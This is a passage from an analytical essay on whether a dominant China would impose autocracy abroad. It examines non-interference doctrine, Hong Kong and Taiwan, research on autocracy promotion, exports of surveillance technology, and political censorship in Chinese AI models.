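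Economic reform was another reason not to back guerrillas in South-East Asia, since Deng wanted trade and investment from the region. The guerrillas were also not winning outside Indochina. In 1982 the party's leader, Hu Yaobang, told its congress that revolution could not be exported, and the party extended non-interference to its relations with foreign parties, which Mao's government had treated as exempt.

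China stopped supporting foreign revolutions partly because it needed Thai supply routes and Singapore's goodwill. A dominant China would need neither, so that part of the reason would no longer apply. But the party had also lost interest in foreign revolutions. When Maoist rebels fought Nepal's monarchy between 1996 and 2006, Beijing gave them no support, and in 2005 it supplied arms to the king. This is strong evidence that it had stopped trying to spread communism, although arming the king was still interference in a civil war.

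### What Xi asks of other states

Xi has built a larger set of doctrines on the Five Principles. His general term for them is "a community with a shared future for mankind", which he has used since 2013 and which the party added to the constitution in 2018. He has since launched four global initiatives.

| Doctrine | What it asks of other states | Position on political systems |
|---|---|---|
| Community with a shared future (from 2013) | Treat all countries as equals, settle disputes by talking, and avoid rival blocs | Different systems can coexist. All peoples share "common values", including democracy and freedom, which each country may interpret for itself. |
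| Global Development Initiative (September 2021) | Put economic development first and help poorer countries with money and technology | Human rights improve through development. No form of government is required. |
| Global Security Initiative (April 2022) | Respect sovereignty, take every country's security concerns seriously, and do not seek safety at others' expense | Each country's people choose their own path and social system. |
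| Global Civilization Initiative (March 2023) | Respect other civilisations and expand cultural exchange | No country should impose its values or model on others. |
| Global Governance Initiative (September 2025) | Give all countries an equal voice, support the UN, and apply international law without double standards | Every country may choose its social system free from outside interference. |

None of these requires another country to adopt one-party rule. In this respect they are the opposite of the Brezhnev Doctrine, which did not allow a socialist country to abandon socialism. Taken literally, they would protect democracies and dictatorships equally.

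The doctrines do not explain how to tell what a people has chosen. Xi speaks of systems "independently chosen by people of all countries", but a military government that has just seized power can claim this as easily as an elected one, so in practice the doctrines protect whoever governs. Carr and Köhler (2025), in the *China* chapter of the Munich Security Report, interpret Beijing as holding that questions of values or governance never justify infringing sovereignty, and that economic progress for the many comes before individual political rights. Such a rule helps autocracies more than democracies, because foreign governments criticise autocracies more often for how they govern.

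The Security Initiative's main demand concerns other states' foreign policy. Beijing presents American alliances as a leading example of one group of countries seeking safety at the expense of others. A government that accepted this reading would have to think carefully before hosting American troops or missile defences, however it ran its own country. Xi explicitly opposes spheres of influence, as Deng did, but this demand comes close to the control over other states' alignment that defines such a sphere. Carr and Köhler are harsher, arguing that China's own attempts to create a sphere of influence in the Indo-Pacific contradict its rhetoric. They cite a June 2024 incident in which the Chinese coast guard rammed a Philippine boat and injured several sailors.

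### A "new option"

Xi has gone further than his predecessors in presenting China as an example. At the October 2017 party congress, he said China's path offered "a new option" to countries that wanted to develop quickly while keeping their independence. Many foreign readers took this as the start of a contest between political systems. On 1 December, he told a gathering of foreign political parties in Beijing that China would not export its model or ask others to copy its methods.

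The two statements are compatible, because other countries might copy China's system voluntarily, as many copied the victorious democracies after the First World War.

The official ideology also makes it awkward for China to impose its system on other countries. Soviet leaders believed they had discovered laws of history that applied everywhere, but the CCP calls its system "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and defends it as suited to Chinese conditions, which gives other countries a reason not to adopt it. Leaders can rewrite an ideology, but to install Chinese-style parties abroad, they would first have to abandon the party's usual argument against Western-style democracy in China.

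### Rules for AI

China has applied the same principles to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they sell AI. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems or social order. A dominant state that followed these rules could use AI to defend itself and grow rich, but could hardly use it to remake a foreign government.

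More detailed proposals followed at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a possible public good for all countries. Its thirteen points cover topics such as computing infrastructure, open-source software, safety and training for poorer countries. Its principles include respect for national sovereignty. The Chinese government also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation that day (CGTN, 2026).

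That proposal became a treaty on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia.

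According to a foreign ministry briefing reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), the organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The organisation was not yet fully operational, and the ministry's spokesman said China would work to make it so. Russia published its acceptance on 18 November (Sputnik, *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定*, 2026).

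The members' political systems range from communist rule in Laos to competitive elections in Brazil. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists broad aims, including international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. The group looks much more like a forum for sharing technology and agreeing on rules than a body that could police anyone's data centres.

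The organisation's relation to the United Nations is ambiguous. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape AI rules outside the UN system. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The organisation is legally independent and promises to follow the purposes of the UN Charter.

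In his speech announcing a new cooperation body, Xi urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" in AI (Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026)). He was evidently complaining about American restrictions on chips, but the same objection would apply to any country that used a decisive lead in AI to dominate the rest. However, China is behind the United States in AI, so a rule against dominance constrains it little, just as the Five Principles constrained it little in 1954.

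### Core interests

In his anniversary speech, Xi asked countries to respect each other's political systems and "core interests and major concerns". Beijing uses the term "core interests" for matters on which it will not compromise. A 2011 government white paper lists these as sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, the political system established by the constitution, social stability, and the conditions for continued development. In 2009 Dai Bingguo, then China's most senior diplomat, put preserving the political system and state security first.

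Treating party rule as a core interest lets Beijing punish Australia for its newspapers' reporting and still claim to defend non-interference. On this view, a foreign report on the camps in Xinjiang is interference in China's affairs, and import duties are a response to it. The principle forbids China to tell Australians how to govern themselves, and Beijing thinks it also forbids Australians to comment on how China is governed. A hegemon that enforced this version of non-interference worldwide would in effect ban hostility towards itself.

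Non-interference also doesn't cover places that China claims, because Beijing doesn't treat them as foreign. Beijing already treated Tibet as part of China in 1954. It claims most of the South China Sea and a large area that India governs, so a dominant China could take these places without admitting that it had breached the Five Principles.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong shows what can happen to a different political system under Chinese sovereignty. When Britain agreed in 1984 to return its colony, China promised that Hong Kong's capitalist system and way of life would stay unchanged for fifty years after the 1997 handover, an arrangement Beijing called "one country, two systems". The territory's constitution, the Basic Law, named universal suffrage as the eventual aim.

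For more than twenty years Hong Kong had a free press, independent courts and an opposition that held seats in the legislature. The opposition could not win control of the government, because small professional and business constituencies filled many of the seats and a committee that favoured Beijing chose the chief executive. In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to mainland China set off months of huge and sometimes violent protests. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. In July 2020 about 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary that the opposition organised to help it win a legislative majority and block the budget.

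On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. The law also covers acts by foreigners abroad. In March 2021 China's national legislature changed Hong Kong's electoral system so that only "patriots" could govern. The change cut the directly elected seats in the city's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90, and a committee now vets every candidate. Turnout fell from 58 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in December 2021. In 2024 a court sentenced 45 people to between four and ten years in prison over the opposition's unofficial 2020 primary. The newspaper *Apple Daily* closed in 2021, and a court convicted its founder, Jimmy Lai, in December 2025. The Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve the same month.

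Beijing has largely kept the economic half of its promise to Hong Kong, which still has its own currency, customs rules, low taxes and common-law courts for business disputes. Chinese officials say they acted to end violence and foreign meddling, and protesters did break into the legislature and throw petrol bombs at police. But restoring order did not require vetting every candidate or imprisoning the organisers of a peaceful primary. The timing suggests that Beijing could tolerate critics only until they had a prospect of winning power.

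Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong is weak evidence of how it would treat a country it regards as foreign. An opposition government in Hong Kong would have controlled a Chinese city of more than seven million people, while a democracy in Brazil has no claim to govern any part of China.

### Taiwan

The evidence is much stronger for Taiwan, because Beijing has offered it the same formula. Taiwan has 23 million people, its own army and an elected government, and the People's Republic has never ruled it. In 1981 Beijing proposed that Taiwan could keep its armed forces and its economic and social system after unification. Beijing added in its 1993 and 2000 white papers that it would send neither troops nor administrators to the island.

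China's white paper of August 2022 repeats the offer of "one country, two systems" but leaves out that pledge. It promises to respect Taiwan's social system and way of life provided that China's sovereignty, security and development interests are guaranteed. Beijing would presumably decide whether that condition was met. The same month, China's ambassador in Paris, Lu Shaye, said on French television that Taiwan's people would need "re-education" after unification. Lu is known for provocative remarks, and this was not formal policy. But it is hard to see how a party that would not let the opposition win a majority in Hong Kong's legislature could let Taiwan's voters choose a president who rejected its rule.

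Beijing has never promised to use only peaceful means toward Taiwan. A 2005 law authorises force if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted. In October 2024 the Chinese military practised port closures and ground assaults in what Carr and Köhler call its largest rehearsal yet for a blockade of the island. Beijing has held back partly because an invasion could fail or bring war with the United States. A decisive lead in AI would remove both risks. The Five Principles would not protect Taiwan, because Beijing does not regard it as another state.

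## Helping autocracy abroad without imposing it

A powerful state can strengthen autocracy abroad by helping existing rulers, without sending troops or writing another country's constitution. In 2005, for example, China sent arms to Nepal's king, which Chinese officials could reconcile with non-interference because he was the country's recognised ruler. China and Russia have both given a good deal of this kind of help, but it is much less clear that they did so because they wanted other countries to be autocracies. A hegemon that wanted this would endanger free countries far more than one that merely tolerated dictators.

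### Promotion, prevention and side effects

Autocracy promotion is deliberate action to create or strengthen autocratic government abroad, such as training a dictator's secret police. Democracy prevention, the political scientist Jason Brownlee's term, is action to stop democracy from arising or succeeding abroad, without installing a particular system. A government that spreads forged documents to wreck a neighbour's election is preventing democracy, even if it does not care who rules there afterwards.

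A state that uses or threatens force to keep a foreign regime in place has gone beyond autocracy promotion to regime imposition. Saudi Arabia did this in March 2011, when it sent troops into Bahrain to support a monarchy facing mass protests. Two years later, after Egypt's army overthrew an elected president, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised the new rulers $12 billion. That was autocracy promotion, because the Gulf states funded a regime that Egyptian soldiers had installed.

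Trade and example can also strengthen autocrats without anybody intending it. A mine that sells copper to China may help fund a dictator's government, and China's growth may persuade politicians elsewhere that their countries can get rich without holding elections. In *Soft power beyond liberal democracy*, Bader and Loughlin (2026) call this pull "authoritarian attraction" and argue that scholars have underestimated it because they developed the idea of soft power with liberal states in mind.

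Intentions are hard to observe, and the same loan or police training course could fit any of these descriptions. One clue is whether the powerful state treats autocracies better than democracies. Another is whether it gives anything up to do so, since a sale at the market price suggests only that the seller wanted the money.

### The regime-security argument

Michael Beckley and Hal Brands, two American scholars of foreign policy, make the best-known case that Beijing acts deliberately. The motive they describe is regime security, meaning the safety of the rulers' hold on power as distinct from the safety of the country. The argument of Beckley and Brands (2022), in *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, runs roughly as follows:

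1. Rulers who lack their people's free consent can never feel secure.
2. Strong democracies make them less secure. Liberal norms expose them to censure and sanctions, as after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and successful democracies give their subjects something to copy. The Tiananmen protesters put up a replica of the Statue of Liberty, and protesters in Hong Kong thirty years later waved American flags.
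3. Revolts spread across borders, as they did in Eastern Europe in 1989 and in the Arab world from late 2010. A revolution anywhere is therefore a danger to autocrats everywhere.
4. China used to be able to do little about this except tighten control at home. It is now strong enough to act abroad.
5. Beijing therefore props up autocrats and tries to weaken democracies.

The evidence for the first three steps is good. Deng Xiaoping accused the United States of waging a "smokeless World War III" against the party. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, told the foreign ministry in 2003 that hostile Western forces were still trying to Westernise and split China. Xi complained privately to President Obama that China was a target of "color revolutions", the name for the popular uprisings that brought down several post-Soviet governments in the early 2000s. The party acted on these fears. *China's rise is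 not making the world more authoritarian* (Bader 2016) reports that it restricted non-governmental organisations after the colour revolutions and cracked down on democracy activists during the Arab Spring.

The argument's weakest point is that both of those responses took place inside China. A party that fears revolt can censor foreign news and arrest dissidents while leaving foreign democracies alone. Beckley and Brands write that Xi sees rolling back democracy overseas as part of his plan to secure the regime at home, but the leaders they quote express only fear of subversion.

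The conduct Beckley and Brands describe is real, but much of it has more than one explanation. They estimate that China spends billions of dollars a year on friendly media, advisers, hackers and bribes. It gives other autocrats riot-control gear, protection from censure at the United Nations, and loans without conditions about corruption or good governance. Some of this would be worth doing just to win contracts and votes. One of their examples also looks weaker now. In 2021 Belarus forced down an airliner to arrest a dissident, and they say that China used its leadership of the UN's civil aviation body to shield the Belarusian government. The body's council condemned Belarus in July 2022, after its Chinese secretary-general had left.

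Taiwan is the best example for those who argue that Beijing opposes democracy abroad, because its success as a democracy embarrasses the Chinese Communist Party. But Beijing would probably also threaten a Taiwanese dictator who declared independence.

### Weiss's reply

Jessica Chen Weiss accepts that the Chinese Communist Party is insecure and that fear of democracy spreading to China influences its foreign policy. But in *Testimony by Jessica Chen Weiss, Cornell University* (2019), given to the House intelligence committee, she argued that Beijing had made the world safer for autocracy without trying hard to spread it. China's growth has shown that development does not require democracy, and its vetoes in the UN Security Council have protected other autocrats. APARC reported her saying at a later seminar that China's strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world".

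China's choice of partners supports Weiss's argument. It has worked with incumbents of every political kind, and its official aid tends to follow its political interests rather than the recipient's level of democracy. It has also withheld support from other autocrats when helping them would have hurt its own interests. Under international pressure, it supported sanctions against North Korea, Libya and Iran. It limited its help for Russia's war in Ukraine because, in Weiss's view, it cared more about protecting its own companies from American penalties than about solidarity between autocracies.

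In her testimony, Weiss said that Beijing's pressure on Chinese communities abroad had damaged free discussion in democracies, and that the party welcomes democratic dysfunction because it makes one-party rule look better. But in an interview for Sinica Podcast's *Making the world safe for autocracy*, she judged that people were more likely to exaggerate than to overlook China's part in democracy's recent decline, since the main causes lay elsewhere. Her essay with Thomas Pepinsky, summarised in Sinica Podcast's *Avoiding ideological conflict with Beijing*, describes Beijing as mostly on the defensive.

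If Beckley and Brands are right, a successful democracy threatens Beijing however politely it behaves. If Weiss is right, a democracy that stayed out of China's internal affairs could expect China to leave it alone. She thinks the two sides could reach a truce in which each stops meddling in the other's society. Finland had a similar truce with Moscow, but Finns had less free speech as a result.

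The seminar announced a book by Weiss called *Faultlines*, but no book has appeared under that title. Her website now lists *What China Wants*, from the same publisher, for 2027. CWP's *What China Wants* (2027), an announcement from an academic programme to which she once belonged, dates it to January. This is almost certainly the same book, renamed, because the publisher's description has the same argument, that Beijing is trying to balance sovereignty, security and development. The description goes further than her testimony and denies that ideology drives Chinese foreign policy at all.

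### Do Chinese ties keep autocrats in power?

Julia Bader, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, started from a theory that supports Beckley and Brands. In her thesis, *China, autocratic cooperation and autocratic survival*, she argues that autocratic powers should prefer other states to become autocratic too. Non-interference should help them achieve this, because it means dealing only with whoever is in office. A president who can announce a Chinese railway has an advantage over opponents, and where courts and elections are weak, that may be enough to keep the president in power.

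Bader's *China, autocratic patron?* (2015) tests whether leaders and regimes with stronger ties to China lasted longer between 1993 and 2008. It measures five kinds of tie: state visits, arms sales, aid projects, economic cooperation and dependence on China as an export market. Four of the five made no measurable difference, but autocrats stayed in power longer when China bought a large share of their country's exports. Neither oil producers nor African countries alone accounted for this result. None of the five ties helped democratic leaders keep office.

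These results weaken the case that China was promoting autocracy successfully. Bader found no detectable effect from visits, arms or aid, the tools a government would choose for that purpose. Only trade had an effect, and trade depends mostly on what Chinese factories need. Even there, causation may partly run the other way, since buyers prefer suppliers whose governments look likely to last. The data also stop four years before Xi took power.

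*China: Same, same, but different?*, a later review of the evidence by Bader and Hackenesch (2019), reports that economic cooperation with China was associated with longer-lasting regimes where a political party ruled, but with regime change in other kinds of autocracy. Bader and Hackenesch suggest that ruling parties have more reason to spend the gains on broad public support, though they cannot yet explain why the other regimes became less stable. Chinese aid did not go disproportionately to autocracies, but studies linked it to more government repression and more local corruption. The United States sent relatively more of its weapons to autocracies than China did.

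Other research that looks beyond China finds a larger effect. *Ties to the Rest* uses event history analysis, which tracks regimes over time to estimate what changes their risk of falling. It finds that links with other autocracies systematically affect how long autocratic regimes last. It also compares Saudi Arabia's responses to the Arab Spring and finds that differences in existing links explain much of why the Saudis helped some threatened rulers more than others. Autocracies can evidently keep one another in power, but if the Saudis had simply wanted autocracy to survive, the strength of their existing links should have mattered less.

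### Russia's inconsistent record

Russia has intervened in its neighbours' politics far more aggressively than China has, so any effect of autocracy promotion should be easier to find in Russia's case. *The limits of autocracy promotion* (Way, 2015) examines Russian efforts across the former Soviet Union and finds little evidence that they made any country less democratic than it would otherwise have been.

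Way gives three reasons. First, Moscow was inconsistent. It backed autocrats where pro-Russian politicians ruled, but where the government was anti-Russian it supported the opposition, which promoted pluralism. Second, it provoked a backlash in countries with a strong anti-Russian identity by pursuing its own economic and strategic interests. Third, most of the countries involved already had poor conditions for democracy, so Russia had little democracy to destroy.

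Kyrgyzstan illustrates the inconsistency. Its president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, was an autocrat who had angered Moscow by letting the United States keep an air base. Early in 2010, Russian television attacked him for corruption and Russia raised the price of Kyrgyzstan's fuel. Protesters drove him out that April, and within three months Kyrgyz voters had approved a constitution that gave parliament more power. The Kremlin did not want that constitution and criticised it, but its pressure on Bakiyev had helped to bring it about.

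Way (2016), in *The Authoritarian Threat*, concludes that autocratic powers care less about autocracy as such than about narrower national interests. Christian von Soest, quoted in E-International Relations, similarly calls the spread of authoritarian practices a "self-serving project", but counts preventing democracy at home among the interests it serves.

These judgements are a decade old and predate Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when Russia attempted to impose a regime by seizing the capital and removing the elected government. The invasion is consistent with Way's argument, since Ukraine's alignment with the West was among Moscow's main complaints. But it shows that a state can pay little attention to regime type and still try to destroy a democracy.

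### Party schools and police courses

The best evidence that China has changed since Bader's data ended comes from the CCP's contacts with foreign political parties, which its International Department handles. Hackenesch and Bader (2020), in *The struggle for minds and influence*, used the department's published records to trace these contacts since the early 2000s and found that they had increased under Xi. In their 2019 review, Bader and Hackenesch reported that the party increasingly used them to share its experience of one-party rule as well as of economic development. Since about 2020, the party has described China's system to foreign audiences as a distinct form of democracy, according to Bader and Hackenesch (2026), in *Democracy promotion with 'Chinese Characteristics'*.

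The Mwalimu Julius Nyerere Leadership School in Tanzania has attracted the most attention. It opened in 2022 and serves the ruling parties of six countries in southern and eastern Africa, all former liberation movements or their successors. Axios' *In Tanzania, Beijing is running a training school for authoritarianism* reports that Chinese instructors there teach how the CCP fuses party and state, and calls the school the strongest evidence yet that Beijing is exporting its model. China would have little need to teach this if it only wanted trade and UN votes.

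But the African parties formally own and run the school, while the International Department has a significant part in the programme, as Wurl found through fieldwork in Tanzania for *China in an African Cadre School*. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *China Escalates Its Political Party Training in Africa* adds that China increased its support for the six parties' own schools on the parties' initiative. These parties have governed since independence and already want to know how to stay in power. Zimbabwe's ruling party, for instance, had revived its school in 2016, five years before construction began.

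The CCP also teaches parties from democracies, such as South Africa's African National Congress, one of the six parties. In 2024 the ANC lost its majority in a free election and formed a coalition with its main opponent, so the training its officials received in Tanzania either did not teach them to cling to power or did not enable them to. Hackenesch and Bader find that the CCP deals with a wide range of parties in North Africa. The CCP's choice of partners fits Weiss's account, but the content of its lessons fits Beckley and Brands's account better.

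China's police training is a clearer example of promotion. Most of it covers ordinary work such as drug investigations, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China has also trained the Central African Republic's presidential guard and Cuba's Black Berets, forces whose job includes protecting the regime. The report also found signs that China may be hiding or playing down the courses most likely to cause controversy. Training a ruler's bodyguards strengthens that ruler against any challenger, and the trainers almost certainly know this.

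### Who wants the cameras?

Chinese companies were selling or operating surveillance systems in more than eighty countries by 2020, according to Beckley and Brands. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined who buys the most advanced of these products. They found 201 export deals for facial-recognition AI by Chinese firms and 128 by American ones, then compared the buyers' political systems.

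Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy facial recognition technology from China. They were no more likely to buy it from the United States, or to buy other advanced technologies from China. They were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with a wider decline in the quality of their political institutions.

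Beijing does not decide when Ugandans or Venezuelans protest, so a rise in sales during unrest suggests that frightened rulers sought out the equipment. The comparison with other technologies also suggests this, because a government that steered its exports towards autocracies would probably have steered more than one product. The absence of a similar pattern in American sales is harder to interpret, because American firms may have refused some buyers or autocrats may have distrusted American suppliers.

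China's government still did much to create the supply. Its police bought facial recognition on an enormous scale, and the contracts gave Chinese firms money and huge collections of images to develop better software with. Foreign autocrats can now buy cheaply what the party paid to develop for use on its own citizens. This can happen without any plan to spread autocracy, which is why Weiss distinguishes the diffusion of digital authoritarianism from an effort to remake other governments.

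The cameras' effect is also uncertain. A ruler who is already turning repressive will buy more of them, so the decline in institutions may have caused the purchases. Weiss cites Ecuador, which installed a Chinese-built system but had too few staff to watch the footage. The administration that took office in 2017 began investigating how its predecessor had abused the system. Beckley and Brands reply that AI reduces the number of watchers needed, and they expect Beijing to make surveillance equipment a condition of loans and market access. If Beijing did so widely, the trade would become autocracy promotion in the full sense, but so far the evidence shows that China rarely refuses a buyer.

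### Values built into AI

Exported AI might also affect politics less visibly, through the answers it gives. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes three ideas about how competition between the United States and China could determine AI's values.

The first is breakaway dominance, in which one country gets so far ahead that its values spread along with its power, as Britain's did after the Industrial Revolution. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks this unlikely because Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months. The second is encoded values, in which people absorb the moral assumptions that developers build into the tools they use. The third is emergent control regimes, Drexel's term for rules that rivals gradually agree on out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did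 for nuclear weapons.

Drexel believes that American policy concentrates on dominance and neglects the other two. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and people abroad are already adopting cheap Chinese models. On this view, authoritarian AI could spread across the world even if American systems remained slightly better, without anyone having to overthrow or even bribe a government.

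Drexel's main historical example partly undermines the argument. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool for censorship. Drexel concludes that technology does not preserve values by itself. If so, foreign users may be able to remove Chinese values from Chinese models, as Beijing removed American values from the internet.

Tests have found more political censorship in Chinese models than in American ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to models from both countries. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as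 many misleading CCP narratives as American models did. The amount of censorship varies with the model and the language. Later that year, the same centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

Many people outside China use these models, especially the open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Three measurements give an idea of how many. Researchers led by Shayne Longpre counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, analysed its own traffic. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use country by country.

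| What was measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Year to August 2025 | 17 percent from Chinese developers, 16 percent from American ones |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent to an average of 13 percent, with peaks near 30 percent |
| DeepSeek's share of AI use | 2025 | Belarus 56 percent, Cuba 49 percent, Russia 43 percent |

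As with the cameras, demand explains much of this. The leading American companies do not offer their services in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, and elsewhere the Chinese models cost little or nothing. High use is also weak evidence of political influence, because much of the text on OpenRouter was code or role-play fiction, where a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square seldom matters.

Users can alter open-weight models too. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Few users will retrain a model themselves, so most will get whatever the developer left in.

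What the developers left in mainly concerns China itself: Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and the party's leaders. This protects the CCP's reputation abroad, much as its complaints about Australian newspapers were meant to, but it does not encourage Brazilians to think they would be better off without elections. A model whose answers about Brazilian politics favoured strongmen would be far more worrying, but tests of Chinese models have concentrated on subjects sensitive in Beijing and would probably miss this bias.

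The values built into a model would matter more if users could not control it themselves. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can inspect its answers, retrain it, or keep using an old version. If the ministry relied on a model running in Chinese data centres, the supplier could change the answers overnight for every school and office in the country, without the government's permission.

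## Whether present conduct predicts conduct under dominance

Even if China's aims abroad are limited now, they might not stay limited under dominance, because China now acts among rivals and would then have none. Chinese firms sell cameras and AI models to almost any government that will pay, and since the 1980s Beijing has shown little interest in changing how distant countries govern themselves. Some people infer from this record that China's aims would stay limited if nothing held it back, but scholars have argued in detail since 2025 about whether they are limited even now.

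### Twelve thousand articles and three phrases

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) makes the most thorough case that China's aims are limited. David Kang is also the scholar who argued that the tributary order kept the peace in East Asia. The three collected more than 12,000 articles from *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and more than 300 speeches by Xi Jinping, and also used *Qiushi*, the magazine in which the party explains its latest policies. They used computer-assisted text analysis to track China's stated goals over time, concentrating on three expressions.

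The first was "struggle" (*douzheng*), which can sound like a call to conflict to people abroad. According to a reader's review on the Sinica Podcast website, the study found that the word overwhelmingly refers to problems inside China, such as corruption, poverty and governance.

The second was "the East is rising and the West is declining", which Xi has used since 2021. *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, a January 2026 article in Pearls and Irritations, calls this a description of shifting power, not a goal. It adds that Xi often follows the slogan with the third expression, that China has no intention of replacing the United States. In an internal speech in 2023, Xi used the slogan to praise China's domestic policies as a way to speed up growth, but said China could not export the model.

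Kang and colleagues conclude that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". They call the aims unambiguous because Beijing says plainly that it cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations. They call them enduring because almost all the major issues date back at least to the Qing dynasty, before Xi and the Communist Party. They call them limited because Beijing has not added to them, even though China's annual output rose from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. The last finding matters most for the forecast, because many theories of international relations predict that a state's interests will expand with its power.

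China's aims could be "limited" and still threaten Taiwan. The study finds no threat to the existence of any nearby country that China "does not already claim sovereignty over", which excludes Taiwan. China's claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, is an exception to the description "enduring". The Chinese government says the islands have been Chinese since the Ming dynasty, but it did not formally claim them until 1971, two years after a survey suggested there was oil nearby. In 1953 *People's Daily* had described them as part of the Ryukyus.

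The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the study's findings approvingly and at length in *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025). That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it shows that Beijing benefits when foreigners believe them, which is a reason for caution about evidence that consists of Beijing's own words.

### The critics

A year later, five scholars replied to the study in four letters, published in the same journal as *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Rush Doshi, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou each wrote one, and Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall wrote one together. The journal printed the letters with a response from the study's authors.

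Gruffydd-Jones objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had admitted that they could not know whether the stated goals were sincere, but they argued that China also teaches these goals in primary schools, so it must at least want its own people to believe them. Gruffydd-Jones replies that leaders need not believe what they teach.

Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter's defence of the study, fairly criticises analysts who treat Beijing's threats as sincere and its promises as lies. It also suggests that the lessons might still matter, because a government that has told 1.4 billion people that China never seeks hegemony will suffer politically if it visibly contradicts itself. But the damage would probably be small for a party that controls the schools and the press. In the 1950s the party taught the Chinese that the Soviet Union was their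 elder brother, and by 1969 it had them digging shelters against a Soviet attack.

Beijing might not need to contradict itself. As one reader commented under the newsletter, aspiring hegemons rarely announce what they are doing. Imperial Japan, for example, offered its neighbours a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free them from Western imperialism.

Ghiselli and Hall argue that counting words can also miss crucial evidence, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. For example, China's national security white paper of May 2025 blames "some countries" for tariff wars and technology wars against China. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, think this obviously means the United States, but a search for America's name would miss the passage.

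Searching for "hegemony" has the opposite problem. *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* examines 1,776 *People's Daily* editorials about the United States from 2004 to 2023 and finds that they have portrayed the country as a dangerous hegemon more aggressively since about 2018. The party uses the word as an accusation, so it would never list hegemony among its own goals, even if it were one.

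A single statement can also reveal more than many routine ones. In January 2013 Xi told new members of the Central Committee that capitalism was bound to die out and socialism bound to win, and that China must lay a firmer foundation for winning the advantage and the future. *Qiushi* published the passage six years later. It may reflect what Xi privately hopes for, or it may be ritual, since the leader of a communist party is expected to say that socialism will win.

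Ghiselli and Hall's most important point for the forecast is that, even if China's goals have not changed, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown". Chinese military aircraft, for example, entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a buffer outside its airspace, about 380 times in 2020 and more than 3,000 times in 2024.

Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu argues in Asia Times that China's claims look static because they were already vast when the country was poor. China had been a great empire and never gave up its claims to territory it thought it had lost. He says its new claims have been small, with the most notable in Bhutan. But China has stepped up enforcement through bases on artificial islands, military construction near the Indian border and patrols around the Senkakus.

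This largely reconciles the two sides. China's claims have stayed much the same, but China has pressed them harder as its power has grown. If that pattern continued, a dominant China would begin by enforcing all its existing claims, which would be a disaster for Taiwan and a serious loss for the Philippines, but might affect Brazil little.

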